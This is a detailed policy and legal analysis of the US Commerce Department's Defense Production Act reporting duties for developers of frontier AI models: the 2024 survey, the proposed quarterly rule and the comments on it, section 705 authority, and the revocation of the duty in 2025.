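To collect the first reports, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The survey went to companies BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The rule was still a proposal when Trump rescinded the order.

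### The survey of January 2024

Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, spoke about the survey at a Stanford event in January 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), companies would have to tell the government about models trained with large amounts of computing power and about the safety tests they were doing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later called the exercise a "pilot survey" in its press release for the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

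BIS did not name the recipients. Another law firm's account, Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, refers to "select companies" and says Commerce had collected responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power. The survey therefore probably covered computing clusters as well as models.

The best public clues about the questions come from a trade association, the Software & Information Industry Association, SIIA (2024). It asked BIS to keep revising the benchmarks it collected to measure general performance and to put less emphasis on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment. It also wanted the questions to reflect what outside evaluators do, since in its view they can seldom judge whether a model is fit for release. SIIA did not quote the questionnaire, but BIS probably asked about these subjects. If so,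 the survey went into more detail than the order, which mentions neither pauses nor outside evaluators.

Three days after BIS sent the survey, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that companies now had to share information about their most powerful systems, "especially AI safety test results". The next substantive statement came on 30 October 2024, when the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024) said that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* repeated this almost word for word.

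The government never disclosed which companies received the survey, how many answered, which models they reported, or what their tests found. It also never disclosed whether officials acted on any of the answers.

By public estimates, no company had yet released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the red-team results in the October statement must have come from unreleased models or from models below the threshold. Smaller models seem more likely, since leading developers had been testing those for some time. If so, companies gave BIS more than the interim thresholds required.

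### How the quarterly rule would have worked

The order had asked for information on an ongoing basis, but a survey collects only one set of answers. The rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 would have made the survey recurring, with an email every quarter and a questionnaire for anyone with something to report.

The duty fell on "covered U.S. persons", which BIS defined as American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and any individual in the United States. The definition does not mention foreign subsidiaries, which, unlike branches, are legally separate from their parent companies. An American group could therefore have argued that a training run conducted wholly by a foreign subsidiary was exempt.

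A covered person would have had to notify BIS if it engaged in an "applicable activity" or planned to do so within six months. The applicable activities were conducting a training run of any AI model with more than 10^26 operations and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster. This wording cleared up two doubts about the order. A company would have had to report a planned run before it passed the threshold, even if the model did not meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

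Notifications would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each covering the next six months. The 15 April notification, for example, would have had to list everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would therefore have learned of a well-planned run three to six months before it began. A company that decided on a run at short notice could have started it before the next due date.

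After each notification, BIS would send the company questions. The company then had:

- 30 calendar days from receiving the questions to answer them;
- 14 calendar days to resubmit anything that BIS found incomplete, as many times as necessary;
- 7 calendar days to answer any clarifying questions, though it could ask for more time.

BIS gave itself no deadline for sending the questions, so if officials took six weeks to write them, the company's 30 days to answer would not begin until then.

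Under the 2024 rule, a company that had notified BIS once and had no further applicable activities would have had to confirm this by email in each of the next seven quarters. After seven such confirmations in a row, it would not have had to write again until it had another activity to report. These emails would have taken almost no effort to send, and a company that wanted to hide a training run would have had to make a false statement in writing.

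The questions had to address four topics, and BIS could add others. The first three were training activities and their protection, the ownership and security of model weights, and the results of red-team tests. The fourth covered other information on safety and reliability, or on anything else that raised national security concerns. BIS presented the fourth as a requirement of the order, but the order lists only the first three.

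BIS's questions could cover models that would not have triggered a notification themselves. A company that acquired a large cluster would have to notify BIS even if it had never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would then ask about "any" dual-use foundation models the company had, and the regulation's definition of those includes no compute threshold. Under that wording, the company would have to report its tests of a model the size of GPT-4 if the model met the definition. BIS's introduction to the rule suggests a narrower reading, because it describes the requirements as intended for models that meet the technical conditions.

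BIS promised to treat all answers as confidential business information. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act forbids the government to disclose such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. BIS also presented the data collection as a study of the defence industry, in keeping with the statute it relied on. It wanted the answers partly to decide whether to stimulate the development of dual-use foundation models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini read this as a hint of government funding.

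### What BIS changed from the order

BIS's 2024 rule would have raised the networking speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. BIS gave no reason, but it may have wanted to exclude clusters less suited to large training runs, in which chips constantly exchange results and so benefit from faster links. But the higher threshold would also have excluded a cluster with 200-gigabit links, no matter how many chips it had.

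The new definition measured a cluster's peak speed "without sparsity". Sparsity is a chip feature that can double the advertised speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS still did not specify a number format, so the order's loophole for chips that run faster at 8 bits remained.

A less visible change affected clusters that companies already had. The order covered anyone who acquired, developed or *possessed* a cluster, but the rule covered only "coming into possession" of one, so its list of activities left out continuing to own a cluster. In its introduction, BIS nevertheless assumed that companies with clusters would keep filing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, CCIA (2024), suggested that the company should only have to confirm that the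 cluster was still operating. That would have been sensible if the company also had to report any expansion.

The 2024 rule would have dropped biological models from the regular reporting requirement. BIS planned to cover those above 10^23 operations in a separate survey, but gave no date or list of questions. Until that survey, a company with a large protein model but no large computing cluster would not have had to report quarterly.

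The clause on red-team testing also left out some of the order's content. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), from a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, pointed out that the order's four named subjects, including biological weapons and self-replication, appeared only in the introduction and not in the regulation itself. The regulation also was not tied to NIST's testing guidance, then in draft. It would have required companies to report the results of "relevant" testing, and they could have disagreed about what was relevant.

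METR also noticed a wording error that BIS had copied from the order. Companies were to describe mitigations that "improve performance on these red-team tests", but if a test measures how well a model can help someone make a biological weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model. METR proposed replacing "performance" with "safety".

### A model released between two reports

Suppose a developer plans in February to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in August. On a cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40 per cent utilisation, the run takes about 58 days. The developer finishes the model and tests it in November, then releases it on 1 December. The table assumes that BIS sends its questions on the day of each notification, which is the fastest it could act.

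| Date | What the developer does | What BIS learns |
|---|---|---|
| February | Plans the run | Nothing, as the January date has passed |
| 15 April | Sends its first notification | A large run will start in August |
| 15 May | Answers BIS's questions | Details of the plan and security measures |
| 15 July | Sends its second notification | Any change of plan |
| August | Starts training | Nothing new |
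| 15 October | Sends its third notification | Training is under way |
| 14 November | Answers BIS's questions | Results of any tests completed so far |
| Late November | Finishes testing | Nothing new |
| 1 December | Releases the model | Nothing, except from the news |
| 15 January | Sends its fourth notification | Any further plans |
| 14 February | Answers BIS's questions | The full test results |

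The procedure works well for plans. BIS learns about the run four months before it starts and has time to ask how the developer will protect it. The procedure works badly for test results, because the full set may arrive 75 days after the model's public release. Corrections to incomplete answers could take until March.

BIS could have asked sooner. If the developer had answered on 14 November that testing was still under way, officials could have sent a clarifying question the following week and expected an answer within seven days. But this would have depended on an official noticing the release date and on the developer not asking for an extension. The developer could also have released the model before answering.

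The January notification might also not have covered this run, because the regulation required companies to identify activities planned for the next six months, and by January the run is over. A developer with no other large run planned could have claimed that it had no applicable activities, and BIS would then have had no new notification to follow up with questions. In its introduction, BIS described the reports as also covering activities during the quarter just ended, which it clearly intended and should have written into the regulation.

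BIS could easily have solved both problems by requiring developers to send their test results when testing ended, and in any case some days before release. Developers would still have decided for themselves whether to release their models, so the duty would have remained reporting-only.

### What counts as one training run

The rule applied to a single "training run" above 10^26 operations, so a developer might have counted pre-training and reinforcement learning as two runs. Two companies that trained the same model in turn could have made the same argument. Suppose one laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and gives the weights to a partner, which continues training with another 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has conducted a run above the threshold.

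Later fine-tuning is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and reports it. A year later, someone trains it further on virology papers, using 10^22 operations, one twenty-thousandth of the original amount. If this is a separate run, it is far below the threshold and triggers no notification, yet it may have changed what the model can do in one of the fields the government worries about most. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, warned in its comment (MIRI, 2024) that fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's abilities in one area for little extra compute.

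If operations instead count cumulatively over the model's life, every later adjustment takes place above the threshold. A start-up that downloaded an open model of this size and adjusted it over a weekend would have to notify BIS, answer its questions, and then continue to email the agency for nearly two years.

CCIA complained that the definition of a training run was unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities. Such a list would have helped the start-up but would not have addressed split runs. A better rule would have counted all training by the original developer and its partners together, and required that developer to report significant new versions. Outsiders would have been exempt unless they added a large amount of compute. Like any rule based on compute, this one would still have missed the virology model if an outsider had trained it.

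### How often should companies report?

BIS asked for comments by 11 October 2024. Trade associations representing AI developers, among others, objected to the quarterly schedule. SIIA and CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber of Commerce wanted them once a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30.

All three thought BIS had underestimated the work. They divided its estimate of 5,000 hours a year by its maximum of 15 companies and got 333 hours per company, or about 83 hours per quarter. This is the lowest average BIS's figures allow, though the Chamber called it a maximum. If only five companies had to report, they would average 1,000 hours each.

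The associations were probably right that the reports would take longer because, as the Chamber explained, a company's infrastructure, modelling, testing, sales forecasting and legal teams would need to work on them together. But the cost would still have been small for companies of this size. If each company spent ten times BIS's average of 333 hours, at $200 an hour, it would pay about $670,000 a year, or roughly 1 per cent of the cost of renting chips for a single run of 10^26 operations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from an advocacy group that supported the quarterly schedule, also described the cost as minimal compared with that of building large models. Unless small firms had to report their fine-tuning, SIIA's worry about start-ups is hard to justify, because only very rich companies could reach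 the threshold.

CCIA argued more convincingly that BIS would have to review large amounts of information very quickly. Officials who receive four long, largely unchanged reports a year from each company have less time for an important one.

An annual schedule would still have been a mistake. If companies reported only each January on their plans for the next six months, the developer in the example could plan, train, test and release its model between reports. With the same horizon, reports every six months would cover plans for the whole year. The July report would have included the August run, though only a few weeks before it started.

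MIRI thought quarterly reports were about right, but worried that companies might start risky runs just after filing one. It recommended requiring a company that unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week. It also suggested tying the interval between reports to the typical length of a large training run. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also argued for extra reports because a quarterly schedule might miss sudden breakthroughs.

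Chaudhry (2024) went further in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He wanted companies to report unforeseen model behaviour within a week of discovering it, meaning dual-use capabilities that nobody would reasonably have expected from the company's planned activities. This would get the most important news to BIS quickly, but it is difficult to apply. Developers train larger models because they expect new abilities, so a company could claim to have foreseen almost anything, and a cautious company might report every odd result.

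Deadlines would work better if they were tied to events that a company can date without dispute, such as deciding on a training run, finishing its tests or setting a release date. If companies had reported those events promptly, BIS could have agreed to the six-monthly schedule that SIIA and CCIA were willing to accept, and still received test results earlier than under its own proposal.

### Keeping the reports secret

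Under the rule, companies would have emailed their notifications to a BIS address. Industry and safety groups agreed that email was a poor way to send this information. SIIA warned against encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately, because an intruder with access to the inbox would have both. It preferred a secure portal like the one the federal cybersecurity agency uses for software suppliers. METR suggested end-to-end encryption, strict access controls and defences against phishing, and the Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform.

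The regulation required email only for the notifications and the confirmations that there was nothing to report. BIS kept the power to prescribe how companies filed their detailed answers, so it could have chosen a safer method for those. But a thief who obtained even a notification would have learned that a company planned to train one of the world's largest models within six months.

SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber also wanted protection from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public request government records. CCIA and the Chamber asked for an exemption, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether there would be one. BIS had already promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act. Adding a sentence about information requests would have reassured companies at no loss to the government.

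Commenters disagreed more over how much BIS should collect. SIIA and CCIA wanted it to ask only for what it needed. MIRI proposed a much longer list of questions, covering new training methods, unpublished efficiency breakthroughs, internal forecasts of capabilities, and employees who had recently left. It suggested three levels of secrecy, with the most sensitive algorithms protected about as carefully as weapons designs.

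MIRI's levels are a good idea, but its list goes too far. BIS would have had to protect the secrets of every leading American developer, and one breach could have exposed them all. MIRI wanted details of new methods partly so that BIS could adjust the compute threshold as training became more efficient. For that purpose, a company could report how much compute it had saved without explaining how. Plans and test results are more useful to the government and would do less damage if they leaked, though leaks of some test results would also be dangerous.

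Secrecy can also keep reports from the people in government who need them. BIS mainly deals with export controls and industrial surveys, and a report that a model can help design a pathogen is of little use if no biologist sees it. IAPS proposed clear criteria for sharing safety information with other bodies, and suggested tagging related reports so that the right people could see them for a limited time. MIRI wanted the US AI Safety Institute, the testing body inside NIST, to receive the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Every extra reader increases the risk of a leak, but sharing a few test results with cleared specialists seems well worth that risk.

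### Fixed questions or open ones

SIIA wanted some questions to allow open-ended answers. Developers often put safeguards in the application that people use as well as in the model, and a form that covers only the model would miss the application's safeguards. SIIA also argued that asking whether a company has the right safeguards is often more useful than asking whether it would pause development.

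These are fair points, but open-ended answers let a company choose what to emphasise, and officials can't easily compare them across companies or years. METR proposed measurements instead, including a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and studies that compare how well people do at a dangerous task with and without the model's help. But fixed measurements go out of date. SIIA warned that companies can game popular benchmarks, and METR expected new tests to supplement or replace the ones it had listed.

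BIS could have asked for a small set of common measurements and left space to explain them. CCIA wanted BIS to develop a standard questionnaire through open consultation and to consult again before each revision. Consultation would improve the questions, but requiring it before every change would prevent BIS from asking about a new danger until months after discovering it.

Chaudhry wanted the raw data from red-team tests, including anomalous results, because companies usually report averages, which can hide rare but dangerous failures. If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon in 995 attempts out of 1,000 and gives useful instructions in the other five, its average failure rate is only 0.5 per cent, but an attacker needs just one of those five answers. However, the raw data would contain the dangerous instructions. As a fallback, Chaudhry suggested that companies report the range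 and distribution of results, which would give BIS most of the benefit with much less risk.

He also asked for anonymous profiles of the people who did the testing, with their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. These would be easy to provide and very useful. A test that finds no biological weapons risk is much stronger evidence if experienced biologists ran it than if software engineers did. The rule did not require companies to use qualified testers, and without the profiles BIS could not have known the testers' backgrounds.

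The Center for Data Innovation (2024) objected to the questions about who owned and possessed the model weights. Open-source developers might not know how to answer, because their projects may have many informal contributors and no clear owner. But the rule placed the duty on whoever conducted the run, and small collaborations do not conduct runs of 10^26 operations. A company that had published its weights could truthfully answer that anyone might possess a copy, and BIS could have let it skip the remaining questions about protecting them.

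### Reports from employees and outsiders

Under BIS's plan, companies would have been the main source of information about their own models. IAPS recommended a voluntary reporting channel for individual employees and third parties, such as outside evaluators. Chaudhry wanted a confidential channel for workers at companies required to report. He argued that researchers are likely to discover a dangerous capability first, may fear reprisals if they raise it internally, and may disagree with how their employer describes it to the government.

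SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber did not discuss employee reports in their comments. Companies could reasonably worry that employees would misread a result, pursue a grudge or reveal secrets unrelated to safety. BIS would have needed technical staff to tell a serious warning from a mistaken one, and it probably could not have protected employees from dismissal without a new law.

Even so, this was one of the most useful proposals BIS received. In the example above, an employee who saw an alarming test result in late November could have told BIS before the release on 1 December, while the company's own report was not due until February. An employee could also have told BIS about a run the company had split in two to avoid reporting it, or a test the company had decided not to mention.

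Chaudhry proposed another check that did not depend on developers' honesty. Chip makers would report large sales, data centres would report the number and type of their chips, and BIS would keep a registry to compare with developers' notifications. MIRI similarly wanted cluster owners to report on major customers, including some below the threshold, in case a developer was spreading out its work to avoid notice. A registry could have revealed an undeclared cluster, but not what its owner was using it for. It would also have imposed reporting duties on many companies that the order did not mention. BIS would have done better to start with its existing cluster reports, which gave it a list of the places where a very large run could happen.

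## Did the Defense Production Act give the government power to demand the reports?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) probably gave the government power to demand most of the reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on section 705, which lets the President demand information from almost anyone for the purposes of the Act. The legal case was strong for reports on who was building large models and how they protected them, but weaker for reports on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because Congress passed the Act to keep American industry ready for war.

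### A wartime production law

Congress enacted the DPA in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and gave President Harry Truman wide control over the economy. In 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of the Act's seven titles expire. Those titles had allowed the President to requisition property, cap wages and prices, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans.

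The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the Act's three remaining titles. Title I lets the President make companies accept government contracts and prioritize them over other work. Title III lets him expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including section 705. Presidents have used the Act for much more than weapons. Trump and Biden both used it for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Biden later used it to support clean energy.

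Any major use of the Act must serve the "national defense", which Congress has defined very broadly. Morrison Foerster's analysis of the 2023 order quotes the full definition, which covers military and energy production, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity", as well as emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705 appears in the U.S. Code as section 4555 of title 50. It lets the President use regulations, subpoenas or other means to:

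- obtain information and require reports;
- make people keep records;
- inspect books, records, premises and property;
- take sworn testimony.

The President may require such reports from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". The main condition is that the information must help him enforce or administer the Act. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress added a sentence in 2003 confirming that the power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The President must also issue regulations requiring officials, before they begin an inquiry, to define its scope and purpose and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data.

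According to Mayer Brown's client note *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), failing to report could lead to a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Renting the chips for a training run at the general threshold costs about $70 million, roughly 7,000 times the maximum fine. Commerce's proposal for cloud providers, which rested on a different statute, had a maximum fine at least 25 times as high. For a large AI company, the threat of prison and a court order to comply would have mattered far more than the fine. Lying in a report would have been riskier than refusing to file one, since the general federal law on false statements carries up to five years in prison.

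Section 705 also keeps the information companies provide confidential, unless the President decides otherwise on national defence grounds. An official who breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000. If a report had revealed a dangerous model, BIS would have needed such a decision from the President before issuing a public warning that drew on the report.

In Executive Order 13603, signed in 2012, Barack Obama delegated the President's power to survey companies under the Act to the Secretary of Commerce, among others, and the department passed it on to BIS. Biden's 2023 order directed Commerce to use a power it already had. Commerce could therefore send AI developers another survey under the 2012 order, even though Trump has rescinded Biden's.

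### How a safety report became an industry study

BIS set out its legal reasoning in the Federal Register when it proposed the quarterly rule in September 2024. The argument starts with military purchasing. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI to make their equipment more manoeuvrable and accurate, makers of radar and satellites use it to clean up signals, and security companies use it to detect cyberattacks. BIS's examples included an AI pilot that Shield AI had flown on a Kratos Firejet drone.

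BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve these products further. Other countries were working to build such models into their defences, so American defence companies would need to do the same to stay competitive. The DPA links the competitiveness of American industry to its ability to support the national defence. The government therefore had to be ready to ensure that defence companies could get these models. To do that, it needed to know who was developing them, who planned to, and who had the necessary hardware.

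This justified the questions about training plans and computing clusters. To justify the questions about safety and security, BIS pointed to the government's needs as a military buyer. A model that behaves unpredictably could cause a fatal accident if a manufacturer builds it into a weapon, so the government needed to know how developers trained and tested their models. An enemy might also disable or manipulate a model, so the government needed to know how well developers protected their models.

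Finally, BIS argued that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use a model to develop weapons. It said the government had to prepare defence companies for this, and that test results would help it decide whether to invest in countermeasures or safeguards. On this reasoning, a test of whether a chatbot could help a novice with a pathogen counted as information about industrial capacity.

Each part is plausible, but the last is much more of a stretch than the others. A military buyer with no interest in public safety would still want to know whether a model was reliable and whether somebody could tamper with it. It would also care whether a model could copy itself, since nobody wants software on a military network that spreads without permission. The results of testing a model for biological weapons risks matter much less to a company that makes radar.

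This reasoning also limited what the government could do with the answers. If a report revealed a dangerous model, officials could use the DPA to fund defences against it or steer money towards safer models, but not to make the developer fix the model or keep it off the market. Mayer Brown still expected the reports to inform further licensing controls, which BIS would have had to base on other laws. Section 705 restricts who may see a company's answers, but those answers could still influence the officials who have seen them when they write a different rule.

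### Did BIS stretch a production law too far?

Soon after Biden signed the order, the law firm Morrison Foerster was among the first to raise the legal problem. It predicted that attention would turn to whether he had the authority to compel these disclosures, but left the question open. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Grabow (2026) argues more broadly that the DPA has become a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy, under an ever-expanding definition of national defence.

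This objection is serious when applied to AI. In 1953, Congress took away most of the President's powers to control the economy but kept those that help the government buy things and expand production. The Biden administration used the remaining powers to address risks to the public. When it announced the survey in January 2024, it emphasised safety test results rather than the supply of AI to defence contractors. A court could reasonably have suspected that the industry study was a pretext.

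The best reply is that Congress widened the definition, adding emergency preparedness in the 1990s and critical infrastructure in 2003. Emergency preparedness covers measures to prepare for hazards to civilians, including man-made ones, and a biological attack clearly qualifies. This would have been a more direct justification for the weapons tests than the needs of radar companies. Yet BIS quoted only the first sentence of the definition in its proposal and left out the one that mentions emergency preparedness.

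Even with that sentence, the government would have needed to connect the reports to something it could do under the Act. It could have pointed to Title III, which it might want to use to pay for vaccines or better cyber defences if models made attacks easier. That seems enough to justify asking for the reports.

### Was a quarterly report still a survey?

BIS has long used section 705 to survey industries at the request of bodies such as the Defense Department, the armed services and NASA. It usually asks about employment, suppliers, finances, production and research. In November 2026, according to a notice on Newsroom America, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to identify obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in defence.

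Unlike ordinary surveys, the AI rule would have had no end date, applied to at most 15 companies by BIS's estimate, and mainly covered subjects those surveys leave out. BIS nevertheless planned to run it under the existing paperwork clearance for its industrial surveys. Without such clearance, the government can't punish anyone for ignoring a federal questionnaire. BIS said the usual surveys sometimes include "a few non-standard questions", but that description hardly fits a questionnaire about self-replicating software.

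The text of section 705 supports a permanent duty to report, although an opponent could argue that such a duty is regulation, whereas a study has a beginning and an end. The section lets the President require reports "by regulation", and regulations normally stay in force until repealed. Under the section's wording, the power *includes* industry studies, so the President is not confined to them. Repeating the questions also makes practical sense, because a single survey of AI developers goes out of date within months.

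BIS's catch-all topic, which covered anything that raised national security concerns, was harder to defend. Officials who reserve the right to ask about anything worrying can hardly claim to have defined the scope and purpose of their inquiry. BIS could have dropped this topic and lost little, since its other three covered what the order had asked for.

### No act of Congress on AI

Congress had not passed a law telling AI developers to report, and an executive order cannot bind companies without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Supreme Court enforced that rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Biden was in a stronger position than Truman because he could cite a statute, the Defense Production Act, that allowed him to require reports, but how far it reached was disputed.

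Two recent Supreme Court decisions gave opponents further arguments. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The DPA's information power does not mention AI, and regulating the most powerful AI models is a significant question.

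But BIS was only asking for information, and answering would have been a small burden for such large companies. Courts have long given agencies wide latitude to request information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's demand for reports from salt producers. The Court considered whether the inquiry was within the agency's authority, the demand was reasonably definite, and the information was relevant. Most of BIS's questions would probably have passed that test.

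Some members of Congress objected to Biden's wider use of the DPA. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) mentions bills that would have prohibited its use for electric vehicles and solar panels. But these objections were about spending under Title III, so they are weak evidence of whether Congress opposed using the Act to collect information from companies.

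A later bill suggests that Congress is not very worried about this use of the Act. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, and the fine for leaking it by the same amount. It would also extend the definition of national defence to public health emergencies, which would make reports on biological risks easier to justify. The bill does not settle whether AI developers must report, but the committee probably would not have voted to strengthen the penalties in section 705 if it were worried about the section being misused.

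### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. A California law required large platforms to report to the state on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A week before BIS published its proposal, a federal appeals court ruled for the social media company X in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), finding that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies give opinions on controversial subjects.

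An AI developer could have made a similar argument. Whether a model is dangerous is controversial, and a company that has to explain how it meets "safety objectives" may have to accept the government's view that its product needs them. The pilot survey may have been more open to this argument than the rule, because one trade association's comments suggest that the survey included a question about whether companies would pause development. To answer, a company would have to state its policy and perhaps its beliefs.

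This argument seems weak for most of the reports. The size of a computing cluster and the score on a test are facts, and companies routinely give the government confidential facts, in tax returns for example. California published the platforms' reports, which pressured them to change how they moderated speech, while BIS had promised to keep the answers secret. The confidentiality rule therefore helped the government's legal case as well as the companies.

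No court seems to have decided whether section 705 covered the AI reports. Courts rarely review a rule before an agency has finalised it, and Trump rescinded the order while the reporting rule was still a proposal. Companies had also answered the 2024 survey, and a company that was already sharing test results voluntarily had little reason to pay for a lawsuit.

### Why the same power does not stretch to testing or licensing

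Section 705 lets officials obtain information, such as a developer's test results, but it gives them no general power to tell the developer how to run its business.

The inspection power is the closest the Act comes to a testing requirement. Model weights are arguably property, and officials could claim that running a model on the developer's own machines is a way of inspecting it. BIS did not try this and relied on written questions. Ordering a developer to carry out its own tests would have been harder to justify. The government can sometimes demand new information, such as by using a survey to make a company calculate its dependence on foreign suppliers, but months of experiments with biologists and hackers go well beyond that.

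The government could have refused to buy a model until its developer had tested it. That requirement would have covered only the models that developers hoped to sell to the government.

Licensing is even further from the Act's purpose. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders, and Title III lets it pay companies to produce more. A licence requirement would let the government stop a company from making or releasing something. Even the requisition power that expired in 1953 only let the government take property for its own use, not keep a product from everyone. Biden would almost certainly have needed a new law to require companies to get permission before training or releasing models in the United States.

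The choice of statute helps to explain why the first federal duty was only to report, and why the order, oddly, made companies hand over the results of safety tests without requiring them to run any. Biden wanted to act quickly and Congress had passed nothing on the subject, so his lawyers had to work with existing powers. He may have preferred a light duty anyway, but the DPA gave him little room to impose a heavier one.

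### Did section 705 expire in 2025?

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times. A 2018 law extended the temporary provisions until 30 September 2025. Congress missed that deadline, and most of the Act's powers lapsed for part of October and November. The law firm Haynes Boone advised that federal agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the gap.

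Whether section 705 lapsed is less clear. Four sections of the Act are exempt from the expiry date, and section 705 is not one of them, so on a simple reading it lapsed with the rest. But its wording gives the President the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". On that reading, he could have kept demanding reports throughout the gap.

The specific words about section 705 should probably prevail over the general expiry date, since otherwise they would have no effect. But they may be meant only to let officials investigate what companies did while the Act was in force, so a new survey of AI developers during the lapse would have been open to challenge. The uncertainty made no practical difference to AI reporting, because the order behind it had already been revoked.

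Congress revived the Act in November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026. The annual defence authorisation act then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A temporary spending law, whose text is in the Congressional Record on govinfo, the government's publications site, moved the date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, so this time the Act did not lapse.

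In early December 2026 section 705 was therefore still in force, but the DPA was due to expire on 11 December. The law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on 3 December that the White House budget office was preparing for another temporary spending law, to last until 31 March. Congress could use that law to extend the DPA again, though Akin did not say whether it would. The House committee's bill would extend the DPA until September 2031, but as of August the Senate had no matching bill. If Congress let the DPA expire, the President could, under the broad reading of section 705, go on requiring reports until December 2028.

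## What ended in 2025, and what has federal policy put in its place?

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports from AI developers but left in force section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used to collect them. The federal government has since relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. It offers to review models with advanced hacking abilities before release, and in September 2026 six companies signed promises about controls and audits. Members of Congress have proposed new disclosure duties, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

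The end of the reporting duty involved three events that are easy to confuse: the revocation, a review that Trump ordered three days later, and BIS's apparent decision to stop work on its proposed rule.

### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists all 78 revoked documents, with the AI order 59th. In the opening section, Trump criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation but did not mention AI.

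After that day, the Commerce Department had no presidential instruction to demand reports. Companies had no outstanding duty to report either, because they had already answered the 2024 survey and the quarterly rule had never taken effect.

Trump's order also stated that it did not impair "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". BIS therefore kept its power under the 2012 order to survey companies, although it would be very unlikely to use that power on AI developers against the White House's wishes.

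Biden's separate plan for cloud providers relied on a national emergency that Obama declared in 2015. Trump told the House of Representatives in March 2025 that this emergency remained in effect.

### The review

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which deals only with AI. It set up a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order, which had already been revoked, and contained no further revocations. Some people think it ended the reporting duty, probably because its text, also in the Federal Register (2025), says it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives".

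Three White House advisers, responsible for science and technology, AI and cryptocurrency, and national security, had to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that might hinder "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, or propose doing so. If an agency could not finish this immediately, it had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

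Trump did not name the BIS survey or the proposed rule. He told the advisers to begin immediately but set no deadline and did not require them to publish their findings. Executive Order 14148 had already required a similar review of all 78 revoked documents, under the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, so the AI reports technically fell under both reviews.

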